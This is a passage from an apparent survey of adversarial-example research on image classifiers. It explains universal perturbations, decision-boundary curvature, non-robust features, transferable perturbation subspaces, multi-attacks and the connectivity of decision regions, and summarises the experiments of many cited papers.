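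To measure how closely the normals are related, they computed the normal for each of many photographs, scaled them all to length 1 and calculated the singular values of the set. These values show how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least. If 10,000 normals were all parallel, the first singular value would be 100 and the others zero. If they were all perpendicular to one another, every singular value would be 1. The singular values fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals and slowly for random vectors, so much of the set of CaffeNet's normals lies along a few directions.

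The researchers then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of photographs not used to find the directions, whereas a random vector of the same norm from the whole of pixel space fooled it on 10%. This helps explain why a universal perturbation made from a few hundred photographs works on thousands of others, since a small sample is enough to reveal the main shared directions. The universal perturbation itself had a much higher fooling rate on CaffeNet, 85.6%. The 2016 paper attributes the gap to the algorithm, which searches for an especially good direction instead of taking a random one.

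### If the boundaries were flat

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) works out how much shared normals can explain. Its first model treats the boundary near each photograph as flat. In this model, a perturbation changes the label if it extends far enough along that photograph's normal, and movement perpendicular to the normal has no effect.

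Suppose that all the normals lie in a space of m dimensions and that every photograph is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A random vector of length ρ in this space typically extends about ρ/√m along any one normal, so its length has to be around √m to reach the boundary. In the whole of pixel space, with d dimensions, the length would have to be around √d, which is 388 for ImageNet. The exact result is that some vector v of length at most

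√(e × m) / δ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of photographs, if we count a photograph as fooled when either adding or subtracting v changes its label. (If the normals lie only partly in the space, the bound is larger.)

With m = 100, the bound is 33 for half of the photographs and 165 for 90% of them. The 2016 estimate for random noise implies that a typical photograph is about 52 from its boundary, so a norm of 2,000 is only about 39 in these units. A single universal perturbation of that size still fooled CaffeNet on more than 85% of photographs. The flat model doesn't rule this out, but its guarantee is too weak to explain it.

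The model is also limited by the sign of the perturbation. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, and a perturbation that moves images of one class across it moves images of the other class further away. If the classes are equally common, one fixed perturbation can therefore fool the classifier on only about half of the images. This is why the theorem must allow both v and −v.

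### If the boundaries are curved

In the second model, the boundary can bend around each photograph, which makes it easier for one perturbation to work on many photographs. A two-dimensional example shows why. Photograph A is at (0, 0), and its nearest boundary point is directly above it at (0, 1). Photograph B's nearest boundary point is directly below it, at (0, −1) when we measure B's movements from its own position.

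If both boundaries are flat and horizontal, moving up by 1 fools the network on A and moving down by 1 fools it on B. No single movement fools the network on both, and moving sideways changes neither classification.

Now let each boundary be part of a circle of radius 5 that curves around its photograph. A's circle has its centre at (0, −4), so its top is still at (0, 1). A sideways movement of x leaves the circle when x² + 4² = 5², which gives x = 3. B's circle is the mirror image, so the same movement, to the left or right, takes both photographs across their boundaries, even though their normals point in opposite directions. This shared movement is three times as long as the shortest perturbation for either photograph.

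In general, a sideways movement crosses a circle of radius R after a distance of √(2R − 1). This distance is shorter for tighter curves, at 5 for a radius of 13 and 7 for a radius of 25. If the boundary curves away from the photograph, sideways movement never reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the first kind of curvature positive and the second negative.

Their theorem extends this to many dimensions. Suppose there is a space of m dimensions in which the boundaries near almost all photographs curve positively along most directions, with a curvature of at least κ. For a circle of radius R, κ in their formula is 1/(2R). There is then a universal perturbation of length at most

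(1/κ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of photographs, where β is the share of directions in the space that lack the required curvature. The second term is close to the sideways distance in the example. The first allows for the chance that a random direction leads slightly away from a photograph's nearest boundary point, and it shrinks as m grows. With R = 5, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.6, compared with 165 in the flat model. The normals need not have anything in common.

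### Curvature in trained networks

The theorem explains universal perturbations only if trained networks have such a space. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how the boundary curves near 100 images, averaged the results and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. Near images they had not used, the boundary also curved positively along most of these directions.

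The theorem predicts that random vectors from this space should act as universal perturbations. When scaled to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images, these vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 images instead of 100. Random vectors from a space built from the normals did much worse. In cross-sections plotted for both LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary was almost flat in random directions but curved strongly around the images along perturbations made with the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm makes no use of curvature.

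Curvature can also explain why retraining on a few universal perturbations gives so little protection, since other directions in the same space still work. It is also consistent with the transfer of perturbations between networks. Some of the most curved directions of LeNet's boundary nearly coincide with those of a second CIFAR-10 network, and VGG-16's boundary mostly curves positively along a direction computed for CaffeNet.

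The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that its curvature at any single point is therefore either zero or undefined. The curvature measurements compare gradients at nearby points, so they describe how the boundary bends over a short distance.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided this difficulty by measuring CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units in place of ReLUs. They also revised the curvature calculation, which they say was inaccurate in earlier work. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. In networks with ordinary training, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative, so boundaries don't generally wrap around images. Adversarial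 training made the boundaries flatter.

The boundary's average curvature over thousands of directions can be negative even if the boundary curves positively near most images in a few of them, and the 2017 theorem requires only those few. Paiton and colleagues built a separate set of directions for each image, using those in which its boundary was closest, and didn't look for directions shared across images. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2017 finding, whose direct evidence from random vectors comes from one small network.

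### Patterns that predict labels

The geometric account describes the boundaries but doesn't explain why training would produce them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a reason for adversarial examples in general. Training rewards a network for using anything in an image that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

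"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of label × f(image) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way within a small limit. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making changes too small to notice.

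To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Repeat for the rest of the training set, then train a new network on the result.

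During training, the new network saw a recognisable cat with the right label only by chance. It still correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. In a stricter version of the experiment, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would mislabel the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their labels.

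This suggests why perturbations transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, the architectures that learned more from them were also easier to fool with perturbations made on the original network. They acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, because another researcher had made some that taught a new network nothing useful.

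### The photograph as noise

These experiments used perturbations tailored to individual images. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examined universal ones. The researchers fed VGG-19 the photograph, the perturbation and their sum separately. For each input, the network produces 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. The researchers then calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlate with those for the photograph and with those for the perturbation. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

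They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs together. In one pair, the sum's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with one photograph's scores and 0.19 with the other's, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those 445, it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the sum's.

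When Zhang and colleagues added moderate random noise to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum still had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores for the photograph alone. When they instead added a universal pattern designed to make the network answer "sea lion", the sum's scores followed those of the pattern, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the pattern acts as the feature and the photograph as noise. Patterns designed to change the label without a chosen target dominated less strongly. For perturbations tailored to one photograph, the sum's scores followed the photograph more than the perturbation, even though the network got the label wrong. Such a perturbation seems to work only in combination with its own photograph.

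If photographs are only background noise to a universal pattern, it shouldn't matter much which ones an attacker uses to make it. Zhang and colleagues made targeted patterns for ImageNet networks using photographs from three other datasets, and these worked almost as well as patterns made with ImageNet photographs. One such pattern, made on VGG-16, changed the label of 93.6% of ImageNet photographs and caused 82.9% of them to be labelled "sea lion". Patterns made with white images or random noise worked less well, so the background does have to resemble a photograph to some extent.

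The pattern's ability to change labels carries over to other networks much better than its tendency to produce the label "sea lion", which is evidence against the idea that it contains a sea-lion feature that all networks share. On AlexNet, it changed the labels of 53.7% of photographs but turned only 0.03% of the photographs' labels into "sea lion". Even on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, the sea-lion share was only 13.7%.

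*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) looked for the same dominance inside the network by measuring the entropy of each layer's output, which is low when a few units are far more active than the rest. In the early layers, photographs with and without a universal pattern had similar entropy. In the deepest layers, the entropy of photographs with the pattern was abnormally low and close to that of the pattern alone.

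They turned this into a defence that needs no universal patterns. It alters ordinary photographs slightly to lower the entropy of a layer, then trains the network to still label them correctly. Across seven networks, the defence reduced the average success rate of targeted universal patterns from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 percentage points. The result supports the idea that a few strong responses outweigh the rest, but it doesn't show that those responses help the network to classify real photographs.

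### What universal patterns teach a new network

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested this by repeating the mislabelled-dataset experiment with universal patterns, each aimed at a particular class. They used ten broad ImageNet classes, such as "bird" and "truck".

When magnified, their universal patterns contain recognisable shapes, including birds' heads and the outlines of cars. The researchers cut random patches out of the patterns and tested each one alone. The most effective patches were also the easiest to recognise. A universal pattern still had some effect after they shifted it sideways or upwards, while tailored perturbations were no better than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels. One might therefore expect a new network to learn more from universal patterns than from tailored ones.

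A network trained on images perturbed with universal patterns and relabelled learned much less than one trained on images with tailored perturbations of the same size. It labelled 23.2% of real test images correctly, compared with 74.5% for the other network and 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 the two networks scored 23.3% and 64.3%. The universal patterns also transferred less well than the tailored ones when success meant producing the chosen class.

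With scores this low, the network might have learned only from faint traces of features that people use. Park and colleagues checked this with a dataset in which such features pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy still reached up to 19.1%, so universal perturbations do contain some weak non-robust features.

They also varied the number of images that each pattern had to work on.

| Images per pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
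|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on real images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Tailored perturbations of half the size gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for patterns shared by two images, so spreading a limited amount of change over several images doesn't explain the decline. Making a pattern work on many images seems to select content that people recognise more easily but that is less useful for predicting labels.

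This finding is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, because a network can respond very strongly to a pattern that is a poor guide to the label. The correlations measure how strongly one network responds to a pattern, while the relabelling experiment measures how much the pattern helps another network to classify real photographs.

Park and colleagues also question how varied universal patterns are. Patterns aimed at the same class look much alike, with similar shapes in different places. The 2016 and 2017 papers had called the patterns diverse because their cosine similarity is low, but moving a shape across the image can bring the cosine similarity close to zero without changing what the pattern shows.

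### How the two explanations fit together

A feature that raises the score for "frog" in almost any picture is also a direction in pixel space that leads into the "frog" region from almost anywhere. So the two explanations can describe the same thing, and Jetley and colleagues found evidence that they often do. They computed the most curved directions for each class, much as in the 2017 analysis, and recorded the class's score as they moved images along them. For one CIFAR-10 network, one of the "frog" directions looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding it to a picture of a deer, or almost anything else, made the network classify the picture as "frog".

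The score curve had much the same shape whatever the starting image, and it was roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes worked too. The circles in the two-dimensional example produce this symmetry, but a flat boundary would not. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast often reverses in nature. For example, a bird against a blue sky may be white and brighter than its background, or black and darker.

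They then removed everything from the images except the components along the most curved directions. The networks often classified test images almost as well as before using a fairly small number of these directions, while the flattest directions were of little use. The directions that make a network vulnerable are thus largely the ones it uses to classify. This could also explain the dominant labels in the 2016 experiments, since each direction leads towards a particular class. But these directions can't fully explain universal perturbations, because most of the Perlin noise textures described earlier fooled a network without favouring any label.

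The 2017 paper proposed making networks robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. If networks use those directions to classify, suppressing them should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested a related measure, shrinking ImageNet photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and enlarging them again, which discards fine detail. This cut the success rate of tailored perturbations against AlexNet from 100% to 41.7%, but it also cut accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the perturbations ten times as strong, though still faint, raised their success rate to 88.3%. The defence by Sun and colleagues reduced accuracy far less, perhaps because it retrains the network to weigh its features differently instead of deleting information from the image.

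The explanations differ on whether the shared directions have to help predict the labels of new photographs. The feature explanation requires this, but the geometric argument works for any boundaries that curve the same way, even if the curvature is an accident of training. The results for images reduced to their most curved directions support the feature explanation, but the 23.2% accuracy in the relabelling experiment suggests that a single universal pattern carries little information about the labels of new photographs.

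A more direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment with random vectors from the curved space, giving each altered image the original network's label for it. If a new network trained on these images did no better than chance on real ones, curvature could produce universal perturbations that contain no useful features.

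## Are fooling inputs isolated points or large connected regions?

The success of universal perturbations suggests that errors don't occur in isolated pockets, since one fixed pattern is very unlikely to move thousands of photographs into separate tiny pockets. Researchers have also tested this directly by measuring how far they can move through pixel space from a misclassified image before the label changes. A related question is whether all the images a network labels "cat", from photographs to static, form a single connected region.

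### Moving away from an error

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's scores along a line through an MNIST image of a 4. The network gave the right label only on a short stretch around the image, and its errors continued without a break on either side.

A single line shows how far a region of error extends in one direction, but the region could still be thin in the others. Tabacof and Valle tested other directions with random noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: an ImageNet network from 2013 called OverFeat, a convolutional network for MNIST and a linear classifier for MNIST. The ImageNet set came from 25 photographs, each altered in five ways to produce five different wrong labels. They added noise to every adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each strength, and recorded the labels.

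They measured the noise by λ, its variance divided by the variance of the pixel values in the distortion that had made the image adversarial. λ ranged from 1/32 to 32. Variance is a squared quantity, so at λ = 32 the standard deviation of the noise was about 5.7 times that of the distortion.

Removing the wrong label from all the adversarial images took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that created them, especially on ImageNet. If the images were isolated points, faint noise should have been enough. The correctly classified originals were even more stable.

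The number of dimensions partly explains both results. An OverFeat image has 146,523 values, so random noise as long as the distortion typically moves the image along the distortion's direction by only 1/383 of the distortion's length, which does little to undo it. The originals also start further from the border than the adversarial images, because the search looks for the smallest distortion that works and so ends only just across. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial images have other adversarial images all around them, but the strength of the noise does not measure how far the region extends.

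Some adversarial images were also much more sensitive to noise than others, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, the 100 noisy copies of an image usually either all kept their label or all lost it. The adversarial distortions contained more extreme pixel changes than a Gaussian distribution would produce. When Tabacof and Valle drew noise from the distortions' pixel values, it changed the labels of ImageNet images more often than Gaussian noise with the same variance.

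Noise tests check only the points they sample. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes PARADE, a method that can find a box in pixel space and prove that every point in it is an adversarial example. It combines an attack with a verifier, a program that proves what a network can output over a range of inputs.

### Counting the directions that lead to errors

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted the independent directions that lead from an image to an error. They did this by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool the network alone.

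Their method uses the gradient g of the network's training error. A perturbation of length ε raises the error by about ε times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between the two. If fooling the network requires an increase of γ, the cosine must be at least

α = γ / (ε × length of g)

The squared cosines between the gradient g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more. Tilting all the directions equally towards g achieves this maximum. In two dimensions, for example, two perpendicular directions can each be at 45 degrees to g, with a cosine of 0.71. A required cosine of 0.2 allows up to 25 directions. Tramèr and colleagues didn't know the necessary γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the set with the most successful perturbations.

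They did this for two pairs of MNIST networks. In each pair, they computed the directions on one network (the source) and tested them on the other (the target). Every perturbation had a Euclidean norm of at most 5.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
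| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The first two columns of numbers are averages per image. For the most vulnerable images, the method found more than 200 directions. Random mixtures of these directions nearly always fooled the fully connected source network, so the errors fill much of the space between the directions, rather than forming 44 thin spikes with correct answers in between.

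The figure of about 25 shared directions applies only to one pair of small networks. The convolutional pair shared about two. The count also depends on the allowed perturbation length, ε, because doubling ε halves the required cosine and quadruples the maximum number of directions. A norm of 5 is large for MNIST, where the boundary of a similar network was on average 1.64 away in an adversarial direction. A different search method that stayed within the linear piece of the network around each image found an average of 2.58 directions on the fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred.

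Tramèr and colleagues explain the shared directions by showing that different networks place their boundaries close together. In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two ordinary networks were 0.32 apart on average, much less than the 1.64 from the image to the first boundary. Adversarial training of the second network increased the gap to 0.63, which a perturbation of norm 5 easily crosses. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues fits this explanation. They averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks and found that perturbations designed for only one network gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations designed for all twelve.

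Some shared directions can be found without any network. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3 and used the difference to shift each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

But two models can both be vulnerable without sharing the directions that fool them. The researchers altered two central pixels so that their values had the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic one can rely on it completely because it can multiply pixel values together. Before the change, over 60% of perturbations made for one model also fooled the other. Afterward, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred.

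### Attacks in random subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues used the gradient to choose their directions, but Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues chose theirs at random in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). For each image, they picked a random set of pixel values or perpendicular directions, then ran a standard gradient attack that could change the image only within that set. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

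If an attacker controls d of n dimensions, the success rate depends almost entirely on ε × d/n when ε limits the perturbation's max norm, and on ε × √(d/n) when ε limits its Euclidean norm. An attacker who controls a tenth of the dimensions therefore needs a max-norm limit ten times as large, or a Euclidean limit about 3.2 times as large, to do as well as one who controls them all.

The formulas follow from the linear explanation. Under a max-norm limit, the largest possible effect is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the altered pixels, so altering a random tenth of the pixels gives about a tenth of the full effect. Under a Euclidean limit, the best perturbation points along the part of the weight vector that lies in the d available dimensions, and this part is typically √(d/n) times as long as the whole vector.

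In practice, success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. This is compatible with the formulas because an unrestricted attack is often stronger than it needs to be. The success rates also include images that the network misclassified without any attack, and the ImageNet network labelled only about 73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

On MNIST, 10% of the dimensions is 78, which is more than the 44 directions Tramèr and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Each of the 44 directions fools the network by itself, while an attacker in a random subspace can combine many directions that are each too weak to fool it. Godfrey and colleagues' experiments show that errors near an image extend widely enough that most large random subspaces contain some of them.

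### One perturbation, many chosen labels

A universal perturbation changes the labels of most images but gives an attacker little control over each new label. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single perturbation that gives every image in a batch its own chosen label, such as "tree" for a cat and "dinosaur" for a house. The method adds it to all the images and adjusts it by gradient ascent to raise the average log-confidence in the chosen labels.

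Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 200 steps were enough to give every image in a batch of up to about 160 its chosen label. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and random noise images worked equally well. The perturbations were much larger than the usual max-norm limit of 8/255. Higher resolution allowed attacks on more images at once, with a smaller max norm.

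Fort uses these results to estimate how many regions surround an image. Suppose each image has N high-confidence regions within reach, with labels arranged at random and differently for each image. With C classes, a perturbation that takes every image into some region gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C, and gives all n images theirs with probability 1/Cⁿ. For one of the N possibilities to succeed, N must be at least about Cⁿ. If the largest possible batch is 100 images and there are 1,000 classes, N is about 1,000^100, or 10^300. Fort gives only a rough size for N, a number with hundreds of digits.

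The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a random patchwork, and much simpler arrangements would also allow multi-attacks. Suppose there are two classes, the boundary near each of n images is a single flat sheet, and the directions perpendicular to the sheets are linearly independent. The sheets then divide the possible perturbations into 2ⁿ parts, one for each combination of labels, so every combination has a perturbation that produces it, even though each image has only two regions around it. Multi-attacks show that the boundaries near different images differ enough to be crossed almost independently, but they don't establish that 10^300 regions surround each image.

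Fort also found more direct evidence that the pixel space around an image has an intricate structure. One perturbation gave an image five different chosen labels when added at one, two, three, four and five times its basic strength. Another was optimised to produce the label "nematode" at every whole multiple up to 60, and it continued to do so up to about 160. Two perturbations define a plane through pixel space. Fort optimised such a pair to control the labels at 288 points on the plane, so that the points labelled "laptop" formed the letters "AGI", those labelled "turtle" formed the shape of a tortoise, and the rest were labelled "daisy".

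Training on meaningful labels seems to make a network somewhat harder to attack. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. It also allowed larger multi-attacks, in which one perturbation controls how the network classifies many images. Averaging up to ten networks reduced the number of images that one perturbation could control.

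### Paths between images with the same label

The letters in Fort's plane look like separate islands of "laptop", but they might connect through parts of pixel space outside the plane. A region is path-connected if a continuous path that never leaves the region can join any two of its points. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for such paths between images to which CaffeNet gave the same label:

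1. Take the midpoint of the two images, which is an even blend of both. If the network gives it a different label, add the smallest perturbation that restores the shared label.
2. Draw straight lines from the first image to the midpoint and from there to the second image, and check the labels of sampled points along both lines.
3. If every sampled point has the shared label, the path is complete. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each half.

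They tested three kinds of image pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. Every pair contained an ordinary photograph and a second image, which was either another photograph, an adversarial image made from a photograph of something else, or a random image perturbed until CaffeNet gave it the first photograph's label. The search found a path between the two images in every pair. As far as these samples show, the photographs, adversarial examples and fooling images that CaffeNet gives the same label all belong to one region.

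The paths were nearly straight. About 80% of random blends of two photographs with the same label kept that label, but blends of five or more usually lost it. A convex region would contain every such blend, so the regions are not convex.

Fawzi and colleagues also found a possible reason why the label so often stays the same along a straight line between images. For two CIFAR-10 networks, they identified 200 directions in which the boundaries near many images curve most. About 25% of a random perturbation's length lies in the space of these directions, compared with 60% to 64% for an adversarial perturbation and 9% to 10% for the difference between two photographs. Moving from one photograph to another therefore largely avoids the directions in which labels change easily.

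A network may give every point on a path the same label but have low confidence along much of it. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths with high confidence throughout. On the straight line between two photographs of the same class, they found the point where GoogLeNet was least confident. They adjusted that point's pixels to restore the confidence, moving only at right angles to the line. Confidence usually stayed at about 99.9% or more along the two straight segments connecting the adjusted point to the photographs.

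Adversarial images connect to photographs less directly than photographs connect to each other. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs of one photograph and one adversarial image. For each pair, they recorded the highest loss on the straight line between the two images. The loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the shared class. The highest loss averaged 2.27 for two photographs and 5.82 when one image was adversarial, equivalent to confidences of about 10% and 0.3%. This difference is large enough to help detect some adversarial images. In the adversarial example they worked through in detail, a path with one adjusted point was not enough, and more bends were needed.

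### A theorem about narrow networks

These experiments raise the question of whether a network could have disconnected regions at all. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that some networks can't. Their theorem has three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than the image has pixel values.
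- The function applied to each unit's weighted sum is continuous, always increasing and able to produce any number. The leaky ReLU qualifies because it shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.
- Every hidden layer's table of weights has full rank, which means that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights. Trained weights almost always satisfy this.

The proof works backwards from the output. A class wins wherever its score exceeds every other score. In the space of the last hidden layer's values, each of these comparisons holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the set where the class wins is convex and therefore connected. Undoing the leaky ReLUs keeps the set connected because their inverse is continuous. Undoing the weighted sums also keeps it connected, because a layer with no more outputs than inputs can produce every combination of outputs, and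 the inputs that produce any one combination form a flat, connected set. Repeating these steps for each layer shows that the class's region of pixel space is connected.

In a layer with more units than inputs, the possible outputs form only a slice of the layer's space. A slice through a connected shape can be in several pieces, just as a flat cut through the fingers of a hand gives separate ovals. In a two-dimensional example, a network with two hidden units could learn only connected regions, while one with three learned disconnected ones. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein also construct a narrow network with ordinary ReLUs whose region for one class is in two pieces.

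The theorem therefore doesn't explain the results for CaffeNet, which uses ordinary ReLUs and whose first layer produces about 290,000 values from about 155,000 pixel values. Another limitation is that the theorem allows paths to go anywhere in an unbounded space, including through points with impossible pixel values. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines a stricter kind of connection in which the path must stay within a bounded set, such as the cube of valid images.

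Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein regard forced connections as a source of adversarial examples. They made a dataset by rotating a single handwritten 1. The first class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, and the second contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees to the left or right. The correct region for the second class would have two separate parts. They trained a network that was narrow enough for the theorem to apply, and it learned the training set perfectly. Its region for the second class therefore had to connect the two parts somewhere.

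Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein found a path that passes through an adversarial image of the upright digit. The network assigned every image sampled along it to the tilted class with high confidence, although many of them looked upright. They conclude that a network should have at least one layer wider than its input, so that it can learn disconnected regions when the task requires them.

### Filling loops

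A connected region can still have holes. A ring is connected, but a loop that runs around it can't shrink to a point without crossing the gap in the middle. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region, or equivalently, if each loop can be filled by a surface within the region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) tested whether the decision regions of trained networks are simply connected.

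They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them into a loop, using the method of Fawzi and colleagues. To fill the loop, they started with a surface that blends the four images and checked the network's labels at a grid of points. If a patch of the surface failed the check, they divided it into four smaller patches and moved any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. They accepted a patch if all its grid points had the right label, or if its corners had the right label and were no more than half a grey level apart per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a patch still failed after 14 rounds of division, they counted the loop as unresolved.

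The method filled all 6,000 loops, one for each of the 1,000 labels in each of six ImageNet networks. Some networks required much more work than others. The initial surface was acceptable for 41.5% of loops in Swin-T, a transformer, but for only 6.5% in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. The finished surfaces averaged about 4,500 patches in Swin-T and 24,000 in DenseNet-121.

To see whether training matters, Swaminathan and Akgün compared two trained CIFAR-100 networks with two that had random weights. A network with random weights gives almost every image the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score so that the labels would vary.

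| Network | Loops tested | Loops filled | Median patches | Share of initial surface with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Random, first | 770 | 394 | 64,564 | 6% |
| Random, second | 750 | 483 | 60,690 | 7% |

The method filled only 877 of the 1,520 loops in the random networks, which shows that their regions are much harder to fill. This doesn't prove that random networks have holes, because the other 643 loops may have surfaces that the method failed to find. The adjustment to the scores and the choice of images could each account for some of the difference.

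Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that same-label paths exist even in untrained networks, and their experiments with one such network support this. They argue from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells join into one large cluster. In a high-dimensional space, each cell has so many neighbours that even a small share of filled cells can connect. If the conjecture is right, connected regions are mostly a product of high dimension, and training makes the paths simpler. Swaminathan and Akgün's results on random networks are compatible with the conjecture, because even the unfilled loops each consisted of four same-label paths.

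### One region with many limbs

A class's region can be connected and still appear as many separate patches near a photograph. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could happen. Its algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step, it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose" and adds a small correction to keep that confidence high. It stops if the confidence falls too far.

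The final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 labels it "goose" with high confidence. The algorithm also worked for every pairing of five test images from different classes, and on an adversarially trained network. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image, but fell quickly just beyond it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region around a source image as star-like, with straight limbs that reach towards images of other classes. They suggest that it may have as many limbs as there are images in all the other classes. If every class has such limbs, then limbs from hundreds of other regions end near any terrier photograph. The "goose" region alone could have many limbs ending there, since each goose photograph could be the centre of its own star. Close to the terrier photograph, the tips of these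 limbs would look like isolated pockets, but each would connect back to photographs of geese.

Fort's estimate covers the regions within a certain distance of one image, while the path experiments test whether points connect anywhere in pixel space. Even if the estimate of 10^300 local regions were right, they could all belong to only 1,000 connected regions, one for each ImageNet class. Similarly, the separate letters in Fort's plane could be cross-sections of one "laptop" region.

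### What samples can't settle

A path or surface that passes every check may still leave the region between the checked points. Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked two finished surfaces at 8,450 points and found six with the wrong label, all inside patches they had accepted because they were small. They also tested their method on an artificial region with a hole of known size. The method left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but filled the loop when the radius was a quarter or less. It could therefore miss holes that small in the regions of real networks.

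The choice of endpoints also limits the conclusions. Suppose that in every class, one photograph in 2,000 lay in a piece separate from the rest. About one random pair in 1,000 would then have an image in each piece, and a test of 1,000 pairs would have a 37% chance of including no such pair. A test that used only photographs could never draw an endpoint from a separate piece that contained none. Adding adversarial and random images widens the coverage, but the searches that produce them tend to find the parts of a region that are easiest to reach.

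A failed search for a path between two points can't prove that they are disconnected, because there might be a path that the search didn't try. Finding any finite number of paths also can't prove that a whole region is connected, because it doesn't rule out separate pieces elsewhere in pixel space.

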